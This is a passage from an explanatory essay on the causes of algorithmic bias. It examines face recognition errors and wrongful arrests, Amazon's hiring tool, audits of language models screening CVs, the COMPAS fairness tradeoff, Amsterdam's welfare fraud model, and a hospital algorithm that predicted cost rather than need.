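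That explanation is plausible and comes from people who worked on the technology, but Google's remedy, blocking the label, worked without any new photographs. Blocking it before release would also have prevented the insult. As with the car-park barrier that missed cyclists, somebody had to notice that one mistake was far worse than the others and add a safeguard. The data and the missing safeguard both pass the counterfactual test, and Google found it easier to add the safeguard than to fix the data.

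### Recent tests of face matching

NIST now tests face matching on a much larger scale than Gender Shades tested classification. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (NIST, 2025) describes a test in which an algorithm searches a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs for matches to 858,098 good-quality application photographs. NIST groups people by sex and by four regions of birth, a rough stand-in for ethnicity. A false positive occurs when a search for somebody who is not in the gallery returns a match scoring at or above the threshold.

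For one algorithm that NIST uses as an example, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. These ratios depend partly on how many women from each region are in the gallery, because a larger group gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. The gallery contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. If the algorithm confuses women only with others from their own region, roughly correcting for group size reduces the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. The raw figures therefore understate how badly this algorithm would perform for West African women in a gallery with more of them.

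Comparing photographs in pairs avoids the problem of gallery size. *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, reports such a test on men aged 20 to 35. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Large gaps like this persist even though the technology has become very good. Recent algorithms, given a picture of Grother with his head turned 90 degrees, could find his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people.

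British police were using an older product. Officers search about 19 million custody photographs around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory. At the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. The Home Office said it was more likely to return the wrong people from some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but the summary gives no error rates for those groups. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the rates at a lower threshold than police used as 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

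Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the tested version dated from 2020 and that its maker, Cognitec, had updated it several times since. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

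Police also had a remedy that required no new software, which was to raise the threshold for a match. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully opposed this more accurate setting because it produced fewer potential suspects. It had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The training data had not changed, so the lower threshold was itself a cause of the extra false positives. The forces' objection had some basis, because a higher threshold also misses more genuine matches. But their choice of a lower threshold put more innocent people in front of investigators, and it affected some groups much more than others.

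False positives in ordinary use can follow the same pattern. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. After false matches, staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, regulators found higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. They barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

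### Wrongful arrests

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 publicly known cases in the United States in which police arrested the wrong person after a false match. Most of the 14 people are Black. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of them. The list is incomplete, since it omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024. Other wrongful arrests may never become public because the person lacked a good alibi or a lawyer.

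The error rates above may not be the only cause of these arrests, because at least four things can go wrong between a crime and an arrest: the model can give a stranger too high a match score, the picture can be poor or the wrong one, the match threshold can be too low, and police can treat a lead as proof.

#### The model

An investigator would have to repeat the search with a better model to find out whether the model's error caused an arrest. This is often impossible, as in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to a mailing list, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator never told police who had run the search or how.

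It is also unclear what the test should compare. In most police investigations, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate then at 100%. A better model would have returned a different list of innocent people. It might have spared Williams, but a detective determined to arrest the best match could have arrested someone else. The model's error can therefore explain why police arrested Williams in particular, but not why they arrested an innocent person.

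#### The picture

Poor images can lead a face recognition system to match the wrong person as well as miss the right one. Grother shows a comparison that gave two different people a high similarity score, using an image of 32 by 24 pixels. In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. According to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, police had searched with a grainy image of the suspect. A sharper image might have produced another name, but checking would require the original system and a better photograph of the suspect.

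The picture mattered more clearly in the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman arrested in July 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she had never visited. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched with the photographs on fake identity cards that the suspects used. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also included the surveillance pictures, as police chief Dave Zibolski explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A fake card may show someone other than the fraudster, so if the card carried a picture of Lipps, the software correctly identified the person pictured.

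West Fargo used Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of photographs taken from the internet, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Zibolski says in KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* that other people came to the attention of Fargo police when they finally submitted the surveillance pictures to a state database. Searching with those pictures first might well have kept Lipps out of jail. Adding more faces to the software's training data would probably have made no difference.

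#### The threshold

Dillon's match had a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities and that each developer chooses its own scale, so the score does not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the culprit. A threshold of 95% would have kept Dillon's name off the list, so the threshold passes the counterfactual test, but only trivially, because a threshold set above a false match's score always excludes it. Whether the setting was a mistake depends on how many true and false matches it normally lets through.

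#### The police

Police decisions pass the test more convincingly because several cases come close to showing what would have happened under a different decision. West Fargo's detectives had the same match to Lipps but brought no charges because they did not have enough evidence. Fargo's detectives pursued her, and she spent more than five months in custody. Lipps has since sued and alleges that police used the match as probable cause without corroboration (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail*).

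Prosecutors dropped a cheque-fraud charge against Osorio after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, writing that there was "good reason" to believe that a full account of how the detective had identified Osorio would have prevented a warrant. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) also reports that, according to the complaint, the department's own policy treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the case.

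Other warnings were visible without special knowledge of the software. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking by a woman who was not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In at least seven of the 14 cases, according to Yu and Wessler, police put the match in a photo line-up. This was poor confirmation because the witness was choosing between a lookalike selected by software and other people who resembled the suspect less.

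Asking an officer to compare the two photographs more carefully is a weak safeguard. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) found that people made errors on more than half of the eight-candidate lists they were shown. Passport officers did no better than students, although specially trained examiners did better. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, may make such errors more likely. Checking where the person was at the time requires no skill with faces, and it would probably have cleared Williams, Dillon and Lipps.

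Some departments have changed their rules. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020, won a settlement in 2024 that gave him some of what he wanted, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Detroit officers can no longer seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. Three of the 14 known arrests were in Detroit, all before the settlement. That is encouraging, but three cases are far too few to prove that the rule works. In Reno, Nevada, the city's liability for the 2023 arrest of Jason Killinger may depend on how it trained its officers, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026).

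The models' unequal error rates probably still lead to more innocent Black people being shown to detectives as possible suspects. But a police database with a disproportionate number of Black people in it, or more frequent searches for Black suspects, would have the same effect, and a list of 14 arrests is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Unrepresentative training data may have contributed to some of the arrests, but the public evidence does not establish that it contributed to any particular one.

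### Whether bias is only a data problem

PULSE, a program from Duke University, produces sharp faces from blurred ones. In June 2020 a user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that the system made everyone look white because its developers had trained the underlying network mainly on pictures of white people. He added that if the same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and was then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun answered that he was talking about this particular case.

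LeCun and Gebru were partly arguing about different questions. LeCun was explaining why one picture was wrong, while Gebru was objecting to a way of discussing harm that leaves out the people who choose what to build and release. LeCun's explanation of the picture is also incomplete. PULSE starts with an image of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels and searches for a realistic face that would look the same when shrunk. Many faces fit, so the program cannot determine which is correct. Training it on data from Senegal would change whose faces it got wrong, as LeCun's example implies, but would not recover the missing information.

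The search method mattered too. The artist Mario Klingemann ran his own search with the same kind of face generator and got more varied faces by starting from different random points. His demonstration was informal, but it suggests that the generator could produce faces PULSE's search had failed to find, and that the training photographs did not fully determine the result.

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, accepts that data matter but argues that choices about the model can amplify errors on rare cases. For example, engineers may compress a network by deleting many of its parameters so that it runs on a phone. Overall accuracy may barely change while accuracy on unusual examples drops sharply, apparently because the network uses much of its seemingly spare capacity for them. Some privacy methods have a similar effect.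 They add random noise and limit how far any single example can change the parameters, which affects a group with a hundred examples far more than a group with a million.

The harm from compression often depends on scarcity, since compression usually doesn't single out a group with plenty of examples, but that doesn't make data the only cause. If a phone company's compressed model fails a small group and its full model did not, leaving the model uncompressed would have prevented the failure, and more data might have too. Hooker adds that developers often have no record of which examples belong to which group, so they may be unable to balance the data even if they want to.

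Experiments on balancing training data have had mixed results, but two findings suggest that adding examples can help a great deal. Brendan Klare and colleagues found in *Face Recognition Performance* (2012) that training on a single demographic group improved accuracy for that group. In its 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST found that many algorithms had high false-positive rates for East Asian faces, but that some developed in China had low ones. Their developers may well have trained them on more East Asian faces, although NIST tests algorithms without seeing the training data.

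Training on equal numbers of faces from each group does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained networks on different proportions of men and women and found that a balanced mixture did not produce equal accuracy for both. Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, got less racial bias by training only on African faces than by training on a balanced set. An equal share of the photographs may still be too few for a group whose faces are harder for a particular network to tell apart.

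The network's design can change the gap even when the data stay the same. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Samuel Dooley and colleagues (2023) searched through different network designs and training settings on the same two face datasets. Some combinations were fairer and more accurate than the standard designs, even those with bias-reduction methods added. A company that discovers a gap like the one in Gender Shades can start by collecting more faces, but it then has to measure each group's errors again and may also need to change the model.

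## Training data that records past discrimination

A model trained on examples of unfair treatment can repeat the unfairness, even if the data covers everybody, contains no errors and matches the setting where people will use the system. This problem is called historical bias, and collecting more such examples does not help.

Suppose a firm has kept the CV of everyone who applied over ten years and recorded whether it hired them. The applicants were 5,000 men and 5,000 equally qualified women, and managers hired 30% of the men and 20% of the women. An engineer trains a model on these records to predict whether an applicant was hired. If the firm hired a share q of a group, and the model predicts a probability p of hiring for each member, the average penalty for that group is −[q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]. This penalty is smallest when p equals q, so the model minimises it by predicting 30%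 for men and 20% for women. Ten times as many records would only make those two figures more precise.

Testing on held-back records will not expose the problem either, because the same managers made those decisions. The discriminating model would score better than one that predicts 25% for everybody. To see the unfairness, somebody has to compare the decisions with independent information, such as the applicants' qualifications.

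### Deleting the column

A model can still score women lower than men after the firm deletes the column that gives each applicant's sex. Suppose that 40% of the women's CVs, and none of the men's, contain the word "women's", as in "women's football team". The firm hired 20% of the applicants with that word on their CVs. Of the other 8,000 applicants, it hired 1,500 of the 5,000 men and 600 of the 3,000 women, or about 26% overall. A model that uses only the word will therefore give a score of 20% to CVs that have it and about 26% to those that don't. The average score is then about 26% for men and 24% for women.

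The gap has shrunk from ten points to two and a half only because the word is a weak clue to a person's sex. A college, a career break or a turn of phrase may help separate the remaining women from the men, and each extra clue restores part of the gap. If the clues together reveal everyone's sex, the model returns to 30% and 20%. A firm that also deletes the sex column from its own files can no longer measure the gap.

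### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known example is Amazon's tool for rating job applicants. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. According to them, Amazon began work in 2014, and its Edinburgh team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each recognising some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, and it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

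Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the programs could still have used other clues, as in the invented firm. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if "evaluate" means deciding on an application. Neither account shows whether any woman missed a job because of the tool.

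The reason Amazon's models penalised the word "women's" is less certain than most retellings suggest. Dastin reports that the models learned from patterns in CVs submitted over ten years, mostly by men, but not which label they had to predict. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the person, a shortage of women would not explain the penalty by itself. Had Amazon hired 5% of the men and 5% of the women, for example, the word would not have helped predict who was hired, so a penalty would suggest that past decisions had favoured men. If the models instead scored CVs by their similarity to those of earlier applicants or existing staff, the shortage alone could explain the penalty, because a word that few of those people used would make a CV less similar to theirs. That would be closer to unrepresentative data than to historical bias.

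Chanda and Banerjee attribute the bias to the shortage of female engineers. They write that it is "probable" that the tool studied the CVs of Amazon's best-performing employees, and that it might not have become biased if the numbers of male and female engineers had been roughly equal. This is conjecture, and Dastin describes the CVs of applicants without mentioning performance ratings. Goodman also offers a conjecture in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the ACLU, that "presumably" few Amazon engineers had attended the women's colleges. Chanda and Banerjee also say that Amazon "promptly" stopped using the tool, although at least a year seems to have passed between the discovery of the bias and the end of the project.

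Anonymous sources described how the tool behaved and what Amazon did about it. They also said that faults in the data led it to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Making the tool treat men and women identically would not have saved the project, because it would still have been bad at finding good engineers.

### Language models that read applications

An employer can now use a general-purpose language model to read CVs without supplying any hiring records. But much of the text the model learned from was written by people who shared the prejudices of their time. To check whether the model reproduces those prejudices, auditors submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, a method economists developed to test human employers.

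*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 such pairs each. The invented candidates applied for real entry-level jobs in the United States, and the model decided whether to offer each one a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, chose only the candidate with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1% of the total. A large experiment on human employers had found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

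None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they did not examine how any of the models were trained, and only one model they tested dates from before 2024.

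In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary for 2,484 public CVs, each in male and female versions with the same jobs, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in wording as well as name, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with the same adjectives and phrases in both versions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four acting as a senior expert. Male-coded wording raised it in all four models in both roles. A model can therefore pick up a stereotype from wording, much as Amazon's did from verbs.

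The two results are compatible, since a model could invite slightly more women to interview and still suggest paying them less. Other audits add to the disagreement. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher marks and Black men lower ones. Also in 2025, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working when they added realistic context to the prompt, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design affects its results about as much as demographic bias does.

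These audits are good evidence that names and wording can change a model's answer, but much weaker evidence about any particular employer's software, which may use a different model, prompt or kind of score. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

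### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

Audits compare candidates who are identical by design, but people in real records differ, and reasonable measures of fairness can then contradict each other. The best-known example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, which scores each defendant from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them were rearrested within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts anyone with a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

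| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows of the table and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued from the last row that a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race.

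Both sides had their figures roughly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score which satisfies the company's standard must normally fail ProPublica's. The proof uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend;
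- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates higher risk;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rates higher risk.

They are related by this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For each correct flag, there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

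Suppose a score rates two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it flags 60% of those who reoffend (a TPR of 0.6). If a group's base rate is 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. If the base rate is 0.4, it correctly flags 240 of the 400 who reoffend and wrongly flags 160 of the other 600, a rate of about 27%. The score is equally reliable for both groups and equally good at finding reoffenders, but people who do not reoffend are 1.5 times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

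So when base rates differ, PPV, TPR and FPR cannot all be equal across groups unless the score produces no false positives or never flags a reoffender. Better prediction narrows the gap in false positive rates but does not close it. With PPV at 0.9 in the same example, the rates would be 6.7% and 4.4%.

The base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was inevitable once the ratings were equally reliable. The proof does not determine the size of that imbalance. COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who went on to a new arrest but only 52% of the white ones. If it had flagged 72% of rearrested defendants in both groups, with the same PPV and base rates, the equation implies that the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%. The gap with Black defendants would have been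 13 points instead of 21, but more white people would have been wrongly flagged.

Other adjustments also have drawbacks. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the Black false positive rate to match the white one, while keeping the ratings equally reliable, would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggests that letting the reliability of the ratings differ slightly may sometimes be better, such as by setting a different threshold for each group. People with the same score would then get different ratings depending on their group.

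This analysis assumes the base rates are accurate, but they count arrests and, like the records behind predictive policing, partly reflect what the police do. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If officers are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, that bias carries through the equation into the false positive rates, and the reliability check can't reveal it because it uses the same arrests. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) identified a simpler flaw, a processing error that had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely affected the false positive and false negative rates.

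ProPublica examined the scores and not the data behind them, so it could not establish that biased training data produced the gap. Even a score built on flawless data would have shown some gap if it met Northpointe's standard and the true base rates differed. Whether COMPAS failed depends on which standard of fairness it should have met.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam ran into the same conflict when it tried to build a system that was fair from the start. In 2019, the city began work on Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of faulty applications. The city consulted outside experts and shared several versions of the model with journalists, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation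 by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age, and the city also tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. In the first large test, investigators rechecked the flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants. Even without these inputs, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

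Historical bias may have contributed to the model's bias, but the evidence does not single it out as the cause. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose group the city consulted, explained that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, a model trained on their cases could learn that the group commits more fraud. But the city found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A model that simply copied them should have had the same bias, but this one had the opposite bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* also points out that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients, and that the city admitted the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

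The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Among people who did not need investigating, the first model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch. Each group could therefore argue that the model was unfair to it. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation, so the base rates differed, as they did in Broward County. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of everyone in each group who was wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for the non-Dutch and 13.7% for the Dutch, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

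#### What the correction changed

To do this, the city reweighted the training data. A case with a weight of 2 counts twice in the average penalty, so weights can weaken a pattern without removing any cases. Among cases that had merited investigation, the city gave less weight to people of non-Western nationality and more to those of Western nationality, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so clues to nationality became less useful for predicting the label.

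On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. The city's entry in a government register of algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the correction also widened the difference in how often a flag was wrong, as well as a gap that put full-time parents at a disadvantage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing nationalities would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, for example.

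#### What the pilot found

In 2023 the city used the corrected model to screen nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. Bias also reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

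Lighthouse Reports suspects that the model flagged too many applicants because its threshold was set too low for ordinary applications, a far smaller share of which deserved investigation than in the training cases. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Both the model and the applicants had changed since the first test, so comparing the two results cannot show how much the reweighting contributed. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because a few months of applications produce only a limited number of wrongful flags in each group.

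This only partly supports the premise that a different choice would have prevented the failure. A higher threshold would probably have spared many people a needless investigation. In testing, reweighting changed who was affected by the mistakes, but it did not lead to equal treatment in use, even though the city had looked for the problem, measured it and applied a recognised remedy. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that preventing discrimination requires dealing with its deeper causes instead of adding "some optimization on top".

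Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

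Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had already measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

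## Objectives that measure the wrong thing

ProPublica and Northpointe both judged COMPAS by counting new arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. An arrest is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. Most AI systems rely on a proxy somewhere, because an objective has to be something a computer can calculate, and nobody can write a formula for whether a patient needs help or whether advice is wise. If the proxy doesn't match the system's purpose closely enough, doing well on the objective can make the system fail at that purpose.

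### A flawed objective with faultless data

Suppose an internet provider builds a program that recommends how its telephone staff should deal with a failed connection. The company has accurate records of a million calls from every kind of customer, and its staff treated all of them equally well. Asking the customer to restart the router takes three minutes and fixes 20% of faults. Going through the settings takes ten minutes and fixes 80%. The company sets the program to minimize the average length of a call. The program therefore recommends a restart every time, and 80 of every 100 callers stay offline.

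No group is missing from these records and they contain no past unfairness, so neither unrepresentative data nor historical bias caused the failure. Adding another million calls would not help, because the three-minute option would still be shorter than the ten-minute one. If the company kept the same records but rewarded the program for each fault fixed, the program would recommend going through the settings. Real cases can be tested in a similar way, by keeping the data the same, changing the objective and checking whether the failure goes away.

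Choosing call length made some sense, because human staff who finish quickly may well be the ones who know what they are doing. The connection weakens once a program searches for the shortest calls, because it finds calls that are short for any reason, including that the customer gave up. Any proxy measures the real goal with some error, so choosing whatever scores best on the proxy partly selects for errors that improve the score. The number of faults fixed is also a proxy, and a program rewarded only for that might keep a customer on the line for three hours.

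### The hospital algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) ran something close to this test on commercial software that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. They are expensive, so hospitals rank patients with a risk score. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

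Unlike most outside auditors, Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later health records, all from one large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

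Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on who gets to see a doctor, so the researchers also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

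To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost less than white patients who were just as ill, by an average of $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions.

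#### Two equally ill patients

In a hypothetical example, two patients, Ann and Beth, each have five chronic conditions. Ann's care costs $10,000 a year. Beth lives a long way from the clinic and misses many specialist appointments, so her care costs $7,000. The hospital offers a place to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000. If a model predicts both costs perfectly, only Ann will get a place.

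A patient with H conditions and spending of s per condition gets a place only when s × H ≥ T, where T is the threshold. This means H must be at least T/s, so Ann needs five conditions to qualify and Beth needs seven. Adding thousands of patients like Beth to the training data would make the $7,000 prediction more reliable, but she would still not get a place. A model that predicted the number of conditions would rank the two women equally.

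#### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. They tested each model on patients kept out of training and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
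| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Only the label changed, and the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled, which makes this better evidence about a cause than Microsoft's improvement after Gender Shades. The table's figures are also a more realistic guide to what a new label can do than the simulation's 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual health, which a working model has to predict from the previous year's records.

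After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That percentage probably overstates the improvement a little, because it is based on health, which the researchers had just added to the label. They hoped to include an improved version in a future release.

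Doctors made the final decision on most patients but corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, which was not significantly different in the researchers' statistical test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

#### Whether the label was the cause

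The hospital case is less purely a problem of objectives than the call centre case, because past and present unfairness helped create the spending gap. Kusner and Loftus (2020, commentary reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) attribute Black patients' lower costs to systemic racism that kept them from treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible causes, including poverty, distance from a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. If American health care had treated everyone equally, predicting cost might have done much less harm. So the unfair history and the label both pass the counterfactual test, but the developer could change only the label.

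Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the programmes existed partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The usual check for racial bias, which compares predicted with actual costs, would have found almost none. But researchers had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same need. A developer who asked whether cost reflected need equally well for every patient could have foreseen the problem from the medical literature.

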